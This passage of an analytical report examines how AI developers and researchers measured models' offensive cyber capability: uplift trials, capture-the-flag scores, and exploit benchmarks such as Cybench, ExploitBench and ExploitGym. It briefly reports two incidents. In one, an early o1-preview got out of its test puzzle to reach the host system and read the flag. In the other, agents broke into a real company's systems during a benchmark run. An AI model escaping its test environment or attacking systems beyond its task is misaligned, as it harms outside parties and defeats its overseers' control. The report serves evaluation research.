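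"No meaningful uplift" can also mean that a trial didn't detect a gain, as in Meta's case. Small trials can miss real gains, and Wan and colleagues acknowledged that theirs could only detect large effects. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the 22% difference would have been statistically significant if about 130 novices had shown the same pattern, a little over four times as many as took part. An effect of that size would matter to anyone who defends a network if it were real, but a larger trial could equally have shown no difference.

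In the main text, Wan and colleagues said that the uplift was not statistically significant and then called it "negligible", which doesn't follow. They were more careful in the appendix, where they wrote that no sound conclusion was possible about whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or some bias in the study.

Anthropic's verdict on Claude 3 concerned catastrophic risk and, like OpenAI's findings on severe harm, did not cover ordinary crime. It was therefore consistent with a 2024 Microsoft report that malicious hackers might already be using language models to research their targets.

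### The Illinois agent and its critics

The Illinois study, published in April 2024, seemed to contradict the idea that models gave attackers little help. The researchers collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly disclosed flaws that the target system's owner hasn't yet patched. Their agent consisted of GPT-4, a long prompt, some standard tools and 91 lines of code. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, the 87% success rate that made the paper famous.

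That figure counts a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The agent exploited all but two of the flaws at least once, so the successes can't all have come from a few easy targets.

When the researchers withheld the published descriptions of the flaws, the agent exploited only one of the 15. It still identified five of them correctly, so the descriptions seem to have helped it attack the flaws as well as find them. The study therefore provides limited evidence about the agent's ability to discover flaws, but its setting is still realistic because real attackers can read the same descriptions. The result matters mainly for organisations that are slow to install patches.

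Wan and colleagues, who thanked Chris Rohlf for feedback on their own paper, reported his objection that the agent may only have been applying existing exploits. The Illinois researchers had pointed out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the exploits. But the agent could also search the web, where someone might already have posted a working exploit, so the dates don't fully rule out Rohlf's explanation.

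Even if he was right, finding an exploit online and getting it to work on a particular system takes some skill, and GPT-4 seems to have had that skill when the other models tested didn't. The researchers gave the same tools to GPT-3.5 and eight open models, and none of them exploited a single flaw. This skill would be less alarming than the ability to write exploits from scratch, though, and the gain over a search engine, Meta's baseline, would be smaller.

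The comparison with conventional tools was weaker. The researchers couldn't run the two scanning programs on several of the flaws, and noted that such scanners can't exploit vulnerabilities by themselves. Their claim that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper than a human expert depended on the assumption that the expert would cost $50 an hour and need 30 minutes per flaw, a time they didn't measure.

The fifteen flaws were also a small, non-random sample. The researchers left out closed-source software and any flaw they couldn't reproduce, and many of the remaining flaws were in web applications. Readers therefore can't infer what share of all known vulnerabilities GPT-4 could have exploited. Outsiders also had difficulty checking the result because the researchers withheld their prompt from the public at OpenAI's request.

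*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still cites the 87% figure as part of a "qualitative" shift, without mentioning the five attempts. It also cites a later study in which the group behind that figure used teams of agents against unknown flaws.

The Illinois result is compatible with OpenAI's original verdict. The study used a later version of GPT-4, whose training data ran to November 2023, eight months after the release of the model that OpenAI's experts had tested. The model processed about 347,000 input tokens in an average run, mostly from web pages and terminal output. A model with the limited context window that OpenAI reported in 2023 would probably have had difficulty with that much text.

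### Whether weak tools and short attempts hid ability

All three developers admitted that their tests might have missed some of their models' abilities. ARC had no chance to fine-tune GPT-4. Anthropic wrote that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of Claude 3's failures. Wan and colleagues didn't ask Llama 3 to reason step by step or make a plan during its attacks on the Windows server, and acknowledged that more work on the prompts or the scaffold might improve its results. They also cited Naptime, a system by Glazunov and Brand at Google that had significantly improved models' ability to find vulnerabilities by giving them tools and prompting them over several steps.

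The hour-long sessions in Meta's trial were a further limitation. An experienced attacker can finish an easy exercise in an hour, but the novices were also learning how to attack a machine, and perhaps how to question a model. A trial lasting several weeks might have found a larger benefit, or a smaller one if people with only a search engine caught up.

These tests probably understated how well models could exploit flaws they had been told about. Claude 3 came close to producing working exploits when it had hints, and the Illinois agent exploited most of the real flaws it was tested on when it had ordinary tools and a description of each flaw. Nobody measured by how much the tests understated this ability, which would have required running the same model on the same tasks with a weak scaffold and a strong one.

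The case that the models could find flaws without help is much weaker. Opus made no progress without hints, and the Illinois agent exploited only one of 15 flaws without descriptions, even though it had the same tools that worked well when descriptions were provided. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's next model, solved only 1% of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, even with tools and ten tries at each. Better tools would probably have raised these scores somewhat, but nothing in the results suggests that they would have made any of these models a capable independent attacker.

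Underestimating a model's offensive cyber capability was riskier for Meta than for the other two companies, which ran their models on their own servers and could withdraw access. Meta let anyone download Llama 3. It recommended that companies hosting the model add Llama Guard 3, a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with attacks, but people running their own copies could leave the filter out and keep improving the tools around the model.

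## Capture-the-flag results

In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 1% of the hardest puzzles in OpenAI's collection of capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle that Anthropic gave it from a well-known public set. For much of the period between, CTF scores were the main numerical evidence behind developers' conclusions about cyber capability. The two companies used different puzzles, and OpenAI rebuilt its own set partway through, so the scores don't form a single series.

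### How a puzzle works

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from competitions in which teams break into deliberately flawed programs to recover hidden strings. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 tasks from four such competitions into a benchmark that anyone can run.

Each puzzle consists of a short statement of the goal, some files, and a program that checks the answer. In one puzzle, a login page asks for several one-time passwords. The model gets a copy of the page's code, containing a dummy flag, and the address of a server that runs the same code and holds the real flag. The files expose a username and password, and the code that checks the one-time passwords has a mistake. A model that notices both flaws can log in and read the real flag.

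Zhang and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 rounds of command and response, while OpenAI allowed GPT-4o 30 rounds and the o1 models 60. The checking program awards one point for the right string and none otherwise, so a model that spots both flaws in the login page but can't combine them scores the same as one that never opened the files. To measure partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also split puzzles into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. OpenAI's o1-preview answered about 47% of these on average, but solved 10% of the puzzles when it wasn't given the smaller questions.

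Zhang and colleagues measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without the smaller questions as a guide, none of the eight models they tested could solve a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 puzzles (17.5%) with a single attempt at each.

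### Why developers relied on CTFs

A company can run a set of capture-the-flag challenges on each version of a model during training and compare the results with a limit set in advance. OpenAI needed such results to place each model on the scale in its 2023 framework. The specialists who had tested GPT-4 could notice things that no automatic test would catch, but a company can't hire them again for every version.

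CTFs also leave little room for dispute over grading, because each puzzle has one right answer. The puzzles require a model to find a flaw and exploit it, the two skills most central to OpenAI's framework. Organisers publish new puzzles every year for people of different abilities. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both sorted their puzzles into high-school, university and professional tiers. Others could not run either set, which was one reason Zhang and colleagues built their own.

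### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's first set had 172 puzzles, and its later cards describe "over a hundred". An in-house expert assigned each puzzle to a tier. Puzzles in the upper two tiers had to require at least two steps of exploitation and could not be solvable just by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived these requirements for the high-school tier in 2024 and did not use that tier in its risk evaluations.

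| Model | Date | Attempts per puzzle | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
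| o4-mini | April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| *OpenAI rebuilds the test set* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12 | – | – | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 12 | – | – | 76% |

The move from 10 attempts to 12 matters little. A puzzle that a model solves on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of being solved within ten tries and a 46% chance within twelve. The change of method at the end of 2024 mattered much more. In September, OpenAI's *o1 system card* for o1-preview and o1-mini reported that o1-preview solved none of the collegiate puzzles and 2.5% of the professional ones. A later version of the model, the one OpenAI released, solved 7.3% of the professional puzzles but still none of the collegiate ones. In December, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) for the full o1 model reported that o1-preview solved 25% of the collegiate puzzles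 and 16% of the professional ones. OpenAI explained that it had updated its method and that the results differed "slightly" from the earlier ones, but the rise on the collegiate puzzles was large and seems to have come largely from the change in the test.

The rescored o1-preview also did better than its successor, o1. OpenAI attributed this mainly to o1-preview being better at following instructions. So a gap between two models may reflect something other than hacking skill, even on the same puzzles.

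OpenAI (2025) reported a similar oddity in the system card for GPT-4.5, its largest language model at the time. GPT-4.5 came fairly close to o3-mini on high-school-level challenges but solved 2% of professional-level ones, compared with o3-mini's 21%. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering, which probably helps most on challenges with several steps.

o3 made the largest gain on the old set, solving 59% of the professional puzzles. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* credits better tool use and sustained progress over long attempts. GPT-4o had often stuck with a failed strategy or printed files so large that they filled its context window. A model that avoided those mistakes would score higher with no new knowledge of security, though it would also be more useful to an attacker.

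OpenAI's scores from GPT-5 onwards can't be compared directly with its earlier ones, because OpenAI changed its test set-up. Epoch AI separates the results into an "original" set-up, used up to o3, and a "refactored" one, used from GPT-5 onwards. GPT-5 scored 27% four months after o3 scored 59%, but we can't infer from those scores how the two models compared. A graph that ran from GPT-4o's 1% to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% would be misleading for the same reason, even though the overall direction is surely right.

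In a December 2025 forecast, OpenAI cited the rise from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which took only three months. This comparison is fairer because both figures came after the rebuild. Depending on how the successes were spread across the puzzles, though, GPT-5's success rate on single attempts could have been from about 2.6% to 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from about 11% to 76%. Because those ranges overlap, the published scores alone don't prove that the later model was better on a single try, although it would be very surprising if it wasn't.

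It is also unclear how low a score of 27% was, because the cards for o1 and o3-mini give no human score for the CTFs, though they compare several biology scores with those of human experts. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) made a human comparison in *GPT-5 at CTFs* by entering GPT-5 in elite live competitions. In one of the hardest of the year, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Both results can be true, since OpenAI's professional puzzles may well be too difficult for most human competitors. But readers who saw only the 27% could easily have concluded that GPT-5 was mediocre at hacking.

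### Cybench and the Claude models

Anthropic reported Cybench results for its models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus solved 10% of Cybench's puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%, with one attempt per puzzle.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 score of 100%. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 puzzles and ran the model ten times on each, and all 350 attempts succeeded. Unlike OpenAI's figures, this score doesn't depend on repeated tries. If the model's average failure rate had been even 1%, it would have had at most about a 3% chance of succeeding on all 350 attempts. The evidence about any single puzzle is weaker, because a model that solved a puzzle three times in four would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

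While preparing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. It warned that the corrected scores for earlier models might not match those it had already published. Comparing Mythos Preview with the scores in the older cards may therefore overstate how much Anthropic's models had improved.

The 2024 results are also hard to compare with later ones because Zhang and colleagues used a much more limited scaffold. Their agent could remember only its last three steps, for example. Better tools don't always help, however. When they gave the models a more flexible terminal and three attempts per puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, but GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. They suggested that the added complexity can hinder a model. Better scaffolds probably account for some of the rise to 100%, but it seems unlikely that any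 scaffold would have gotten the 2024 models to that score.

### What a professional-level puzzle leaves out

Every capture-the-flag puzzle has a solution. Zhang and colleagues wrote a script to solve each puzzle and ran the scripts automatically to check that the puzzles still worked. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI likewise says it chose only puzzles that came with at least a rough guide to the answer. A fair test needs solvable puzzles, but a guaranteed solution gives the model a reason to keep going that a real attacker doesn't have. Someone testing a library's website may spend a week on the renewal page looking for a flaw that isn't there, and much of her skill is in deciding when to try something else.

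The model also has little code to search. The login-page puzzle has eight files, any of which might matter, while a web browser has millions of lines of code, almost all of them irrelevant to any particular attack. A model that reads eight files perfectly may still have no good way to choose which part of a browser to read.

A CTF also has a clear goal, which is to recover a flag that the model can usually recognise. In a real network, the valuable targets aren't labelled. When OpenAI introduced simulated networks alongside its CTFs in April 2025, it noted that most of the individual steps were familiar and that a model should manage them. It expected models to struggle because they wouldn't know where the weaknesses were and would have to work out the order of the steps.

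The puzzle servers also have no one defending them. They don't block an address or change a password in response to what the model does, so it can make eleven noisy, clumsy attempts and still succeed on the twelfth.

In one respect, CTFs are harder than many real attacks. Contest organisers choose subtle flaws to challenge skilled people, whereas a real target may simply be running old software or reusing a password. A model that fails at professional puzzles might still be able to attack such a target. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTFs are effective proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs involve flaws that have occurred in actual software. Their argument is more convincing for single skills than for whole operations because, as they acknowledge, each puzzle usually tests one skill.

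An average score also mixes skills that differ greatly in their value to an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that American and British government testers found o1 performed about as well as comparable models overall but was better at cyber challenges involving cryptography. A model that breaks badly designed ciphers can earn the same score as one that breaks into websites, but the library should worry more about the second.

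### Leaked solutions, grading errors and changing sets

Competitors often publish their solutions to puzzles, and a model may have read them during training. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested Claude 3 on puzzles from a competition run by New York University students. The model beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The drop suggests that the model had seen some of the earlier answers, though the 2023 puzzles could also have been harder. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took its puzzles from a collection based on the same competition. Zhang and colleagues class that collection as university-level, which also makes it doubtful that everyone meant the same thing by "professional".

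A model that can search the web can look up solutions it hasn't memorised. OpenAI published CTF results for o3 and o4-mini only from runs without web browsing, because the answers were online.

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using recent puzzles. Nearly all the successes of the models they tested were on puzzles released after training ended, though they could not tell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its training data was too recent. That protection wore off after they published Cybench's code and data in 2024. By 2026, a new model could have trained on the puzzles and on discussions of them. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview covers leaked answers for several other benchmarks but reports no such check for Cybench. Leaks are unlikely to explain most of the model's skill, because Anthropic also reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in real software. They could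 still explain some of the difference between scores of, say, 95% and 100%.

Faults in a test can raise or lower a score. The grading errors that Anthropic found made its earlier models look less capable than they were. Servers that fail to start also lower scores, because a model can't attack them. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* says that the company had updated less than 10% of the puzzles to fix such faults, and that it included older models' scores for reference only.

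Other faults let a model succeed too easily. OpenAI found that most of the professional puzzles that o1-preview and o1-mini solved had shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. One puzzle was supposed to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. These shortcuts partly explain why both models did better on professional puzzles than on collegiate ones. Using them was legitimate, since a real attacker would do the same, but they made the puzzles easier than their labels suggested.

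In one test, a puzzle's server failed to start while an early version of o1-preview was working on it. The model used a configuration mistake to reach the system running the test, started its own copy of the broken puzzle and read the flag. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and said that its test system had remained secure. An automatic checker would have counted the puzzle as solved because the flag was correct. The model never found the intended flaw, though in a sense it still showed some ability to break into a system.

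Anthropic left out five of Cybench's 40 puzzles, citing infrastructural constraints. At worst, if Mythos Preview had failed all five, its score on the full set would have been 87.5%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left them out because they were difficult. But the same omission could matter more for a weaker model, whose score depends on whether the missing puzzles were easy or hard.

OpenAI also warned that its margins of error for pass@1 can be too narrow, especially when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. It calculated them by resampling a model's attempts at the same puzzles, which accounts for luck in individual attempts but not for all of the luck in the choice of puzzles.

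### How saturation changed the verdicts

The cybersecurity section of the *GPT-4o System Card* gives CTF results as its only evidence for a rating of Low. This inference was reasonable, because a model that can't solve a small, self-contained puzzle with the right tools and ten tries is unlikely to break into a defended network, which takes similar skills and others.

The inference depends on whether the test brought out everything the model could do. OpenAI repeatedly described its results as lower bounds, and the rescoring of o1-preview shows that a first measurement can be far too low. Similarly, when METR tested o1 on a different set of tasks, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly, even after METR had adapted its scaffold to the model. OpenAI kept o1-preview at Low after the rescoring. That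 may have been right, but OpenAI didn't state in the cards for the o1 models what CTF score would have counted against a Low rating, so a reader can't tell how close o1-preview came.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025, rated the web research agent Medium for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low.

By April 2025, OpenAI could no longer point to low CTF scores for reassurance, because o3 solved most of the professional puzzles. But neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete either of OpenAI's two simulated networks without being given part of the solution, so OpenAI did not consider them a high risk for autonomous operations. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later reached 76% on the rebuilt CTF set, and OpenAI still placed it below High.

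A perfect score is even less informative. A model that can solve any contained puzzle but gets lost in a real network would score 100% on Cybench, and so would one that could take over a well-defended company. A perfect score is therefore no reason to think that a new model is more like the second than the first. A score of 1% would be good evidence that a new model is not like the second, since such a capable model would be very unlikely to score so low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws the same distinction.

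Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Cybench in its Mythos Preview card, calling it "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". It based its decision to withhold the model from general release on the flaws the model had found and exploited in real software. The card also reports that the model failed to complete one simulated industrial network, a limit that its CTF results did not reveal.

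Saturation also made it harder to compare models with each other. Newer and harder tests of exploit writing showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other benchmarks, which led some sceptics to argue that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI found that scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, which could hide a large difference between the two models, and that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

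OpenAI still reported professional-level CTF results in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, alongside results from a web-exploit test, simulated networks and an outside evaluation by Irregular. Anthropic's models had saturated nearly all of its CTF-style tests, and the company was considering whether to keep reporting them. CTFs could still be worth running on smaller and cheaper models, which might score low, and a low score would be some evidence of low risk.

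## Writing exploits for known vulnerabilities

As fewer puzzles remained hard for models, researchers built tests from known flaws in real software, as Illinois researchers did in 2024. If an organization is slow to install a patch, a tester can read what the patch fixed and write an exploit for that flaw.

Five such tests matter most to the developers' conclusions. They differ in how much information the model gets, what counts as success and which of the software's usual protections stay on. Two of them use V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. One also uses the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

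| Test | Flaws | What the model is given | What counts as success | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications, of which OpenAI uses 34 | In OpenAI's version, no description of the flaw and no source code | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading files or gaining higher privileges | Those that guard a program's memory, central to the other tests, matter little for web flaws |
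| CyberGym | 1,507 in 188 open-source projects | A description of the flaw, the source code and a copy of the program | An input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one | Extra checks deliberately crash the program when it misuses memory |
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of crashes | All the crashes, with one group as a starting point | Copying a secret file, which requires running the model's own code; half marks for partial control | Browser's process sandbox and other outer layers absent |
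| ExploitBench | 41 in V8 | A description, the source code and the patch | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running the model's own code | V8's own protections on |
| ExploitGym | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code to read a secret, by way of the given flaw | Off in the main results |

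### Crashes and web attacks

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on flaws found by a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. The model is given a description of a flaw and must write an input that triggers it. The paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report. In 2025 the best models succeeded about a fifth of the time. GPT-5 scored 22.0% when it reasoned at length before acting and 7.7% when it didn't. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each task, compared with 67% for its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

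A crash shows that a flaw is real but gives an attacker no access. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise earlier tests for treating a crash as the end goal, because most of the difficulty comes after it. CyberGym does not measure whether a model can turn flaws into usable parts of an attack or combine those parts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that these abilities were their main concern about Mythos Preview.

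CyberGym's highest scores are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, and that the instructions didn't make clear that only the named flaw counted. According to Anthropic, frontier models crash the program through some flaw more than 95% of the time, so much of the gap between 83% and 100% may come from models triggering a flaw other than the named one. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which nearly halved Mythos Preview's lead. By September 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system cards because it considered the benchmark saturated.

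CVE-Bench requires a harmful result. Lee and Brumley give 13% as the best early published result. In OpenAI's version, the model must find the flaw before exploiting it, so it could fail at either step. The Illinois agent failed almost completely without descriptions of the flaws, which suggests that withholding them can greatly lower a score.

### Firefox 147 and its two easiest bugs

Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148. The model was much worse at exploiting them, succeeding twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this exercise into a standard test with 250 trials, five starting from each of 50 groups of crashes. The model can see all the crashes, so it must also choose which one to work on.

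Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 trials, about 72% of the total, and gained partial control of the program in 29 more. But nearly every success used the same two bugs, whichever group the model started from.

Anthropic therefore removed the crashes caused by those two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the two older models. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could use four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. Unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher without the two best bugs than with them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two as the best candidates but couldn't turn them into exploits. With them gone, it explored the other crashes more deeply.

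So the 72% mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview could use two highly exploitable bugs. It is poor evidence of what share of Firefox's flaws the model could exploit. That share may not matter to an attacker, who needs only one working exploit. But a model's score on such a test could drop sharply if the next version of the browser had no bugs that were as easy to exploit.

Later results show that a model can often gain partial control without completing an exploit. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 245 full exploits for Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model at the time, 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 trials but completed the exploit in only 60% of them, while Mythos 5 gained it in 225 and completed all but four. Anthropic likewise described Opus 5, which it had not trained specifically for cyber tasks, as better than before at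 identifying flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials, so the test has little room left to measure further improvement. None of these exploits would have taken over a normal Firefox by itself, because the test leaves out the sandbox that surrounds the part under attack.

### The ladder in ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is a hard target. It runs on billions of devices, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a given flaw, even if the flaw is already public. They divided the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers. The model had to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, escape the sandbox, and take over the program. Software checked each capability, with no human or AI judge. Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 rounds of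 thinking and acting per run.

| Furthest stages reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Got out of V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 |

A test that stopped at the second row would have made the two models look broadly similar in ability. They differ greatly only near the top, which supports Lee and Brumley's complaint about crash tests.

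The 18 flaws are those that Mythos Preview exploited in at least one of three runs. It typically succeeded in two. A run cost about $204 on average, so each exploited flaw cost roughly $1,400 including failed runs, well below Google's $10,000 reward.

In a second version of the test, the software prompted a model to continue when it stopped early and to wrap up when it was running out of rounds. These prompts were automatic, although The Decoder called them human hints. Their effects were mixed, with Mythos Preview exploiting 16 flaws to run its own code when prompted, 18 without the prompts, and 21 across both versions. GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when it used OpenAI's own programming tool, exploiting one flaw in the paper's results and two by the time Cheng and colleagues wrote a week later.

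ExploitBench, like the Firefox test, leaves out the browser's outer sandbox, so running code inside V8 is comparable to controlling a single browser tab.

### ExploitGym with and without protections

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to CyberGym with the same lead author, gave each model two hours and one attempt per flaw. With protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 120 and GPT-5.4 54. No other model exploited more than 15. GPT-5.5 exploited more Linux kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, 22 to 12, and the paper treats success on the kernel as an especially strong sign of advanced ability.

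The researchers then switched the usual protections back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54. The protections stopped most of the exploits, but the best model still succeeded on more than a quarter of its tasks. These counts are probably slightly low, because given a second attempt, a model might have solved some of the tasks it had failed at first, even with protections on.

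A run in ExploitGym succeeds only if the model uses the flaw it was given, which an AI judge checks by reading the record of the run. Counting every run in which the model obtained the secret by any route raises Mythos Preview's total to 226 and GPT-5.5's to 210. GPT-5.5 trails by 24% on the strict count but by only 7% on the looser one. The strict count is useful to a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is, but the looser count is a better measure of danger because an attacker can use any way in. Models can also abandon the assigned approach altogether, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into a real company's systems during an ExploitGym run.

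The time limit held some models back more than others. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Persistence also affected the results. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the records, Opus 4.7 often concluded early that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped trying.

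A model is sometimes right to give up on a flaw. Many of ExploitGym's flaws came from automated searches for crashes, and some may be useless to an attacker, whereas Lee and Brumley chose flaws for ExploitBench that people knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable. This probably explains much of the difference between the two tests' results. With V8's protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (44%) but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%). Lee and Brumley also gave the model the patch and three runs, which must have helped.

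### How high a score can go

ExploitGym's makers estimated for Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in the test can be exploited. If the midpoint of 65% is right, about 584 of the 898 tasks are possible. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, which is 17.5% of all tasks but about 27% of the possible ones.

For a stronger model the correction changes the picture more. Suppose a model scores 48.5%. Its share of what is possible is

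0.485 / 0.65 ≈ 0.75.

The model failed at about a quarter of what it could have done, although taking 100% as the maximum would suggest it failed at more than half. Using the makers' full range, it succeeded at between 69% and 81% of what it could have done.

This calculation is valid only if the score and the ceiling refer to the same settings. The 65% estimate assumes that protections are off. With them on, fewer flaws are exploitable, so a score of 48.5% would be more impressive, though nobody has estimated by how much. The score must also count only exploits of the supplied flaw, since a model can succeed on a task whose supplied flaw is unexploitable by exploiting a different one. A longer time limit raises scores but does not change the ceiling. Anthropic's September card reports results for both two and six hours, on a version of the test with 869 flaws, for which the 65% estimate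 may be slightly off.

The ceiling is an expert guess, because Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task. All their experiments together produced exploits for 239 flaws, or 27%, which is the only part of the ceiling they have demonstrated.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI needed such ceilings because it was combining about fifteen cyber tests, most of them concerned with exploitation, into a single index. The index adjusts for each test's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. Mythos Preview's ability in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which would have predicted that level in about November (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

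The direction of this result seems reliable, but the size of the lead is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and much of Mythos Preview's gain came from a handful of tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Anthropic helped run the model on both. The ExploitBench researchers checked the transcripts, but only another Claude model judged Anthropic's runs in ExploitGym.

Published scores could make GPT-5.5 look either equal to Mythos Preview or far behind it, because two models had been called Mythos Preview. One was an early snapshot saved during training, and the other was the finished model that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the April version was much stronger.

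Anthropic's card of 7 April describes the finished model, but the outside cyber testing it reports used an early snapshot, which failed to complete a simulated industrial network. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that the April version had completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If that was the same network, readers of the card would have wrongly concluded that the finished model couldn't complete it.

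### A perfect score and twenty newer flaws

ExploitBench was useful for measuring the best models for less than four months. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. The same day, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had averaged 11.80 of the 16 capabilities, or 12.61 with automatic prompts, and had executed its own code in 222 of 410 runs. Mythos Preview had averaged 9.55 on the same test, or 9.90 with automatic prompts.

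Astra's result shows that all 41 flaws can be exploited, so ExploitBench has no unknown maximum score like ExploitGym's. But OpenAI suspected, with good reason, that the result was contaminated by leaked answers, a problem that also affects CTFs. Working exploits for some V8 flaws are public, and Lee and Brumley had posted their test online with full records of the publicly available models attempting it. A model trained later could have learned from those records. The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026, after the records appeared and after Mozilla had patched the Firefox bugs.

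A high score can still be informative despite contamination. For one of the 41 flaws, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee said he had once discussed the same approach in private and dismissed it as too complex. He also said that nothing public described it, which means Mythos Preview hadn't copied it.

Testing models on newer flaws reduces the chance that they succeed from memory. In 2025 Wang and colleagues compared older and more recent flaws in CyberGym and found no strong effect of contamination, but the models of that year solved only a fifth of the tasks and had finished training before the test was public. Anthropic made a similar comparison using financial contracts that run as code. Ten models together exploited 51% of the full set. Three of them together exploited 56% of the contracts that real attackers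 had exploited only after the models' training data ended, so there was no sign that memory had inflated the scores.

OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. It reported that Astra exploited them to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, while producing far less text, and that Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. This is good evidence that Astra's skill extends beyond memorised answers. But the set is too small for fine comparisons, because a model that could exploit half of all such flaws would usually score somewhere between 6 and 14 out of 20 by chance. OpenAI also keeps the set internal, which protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

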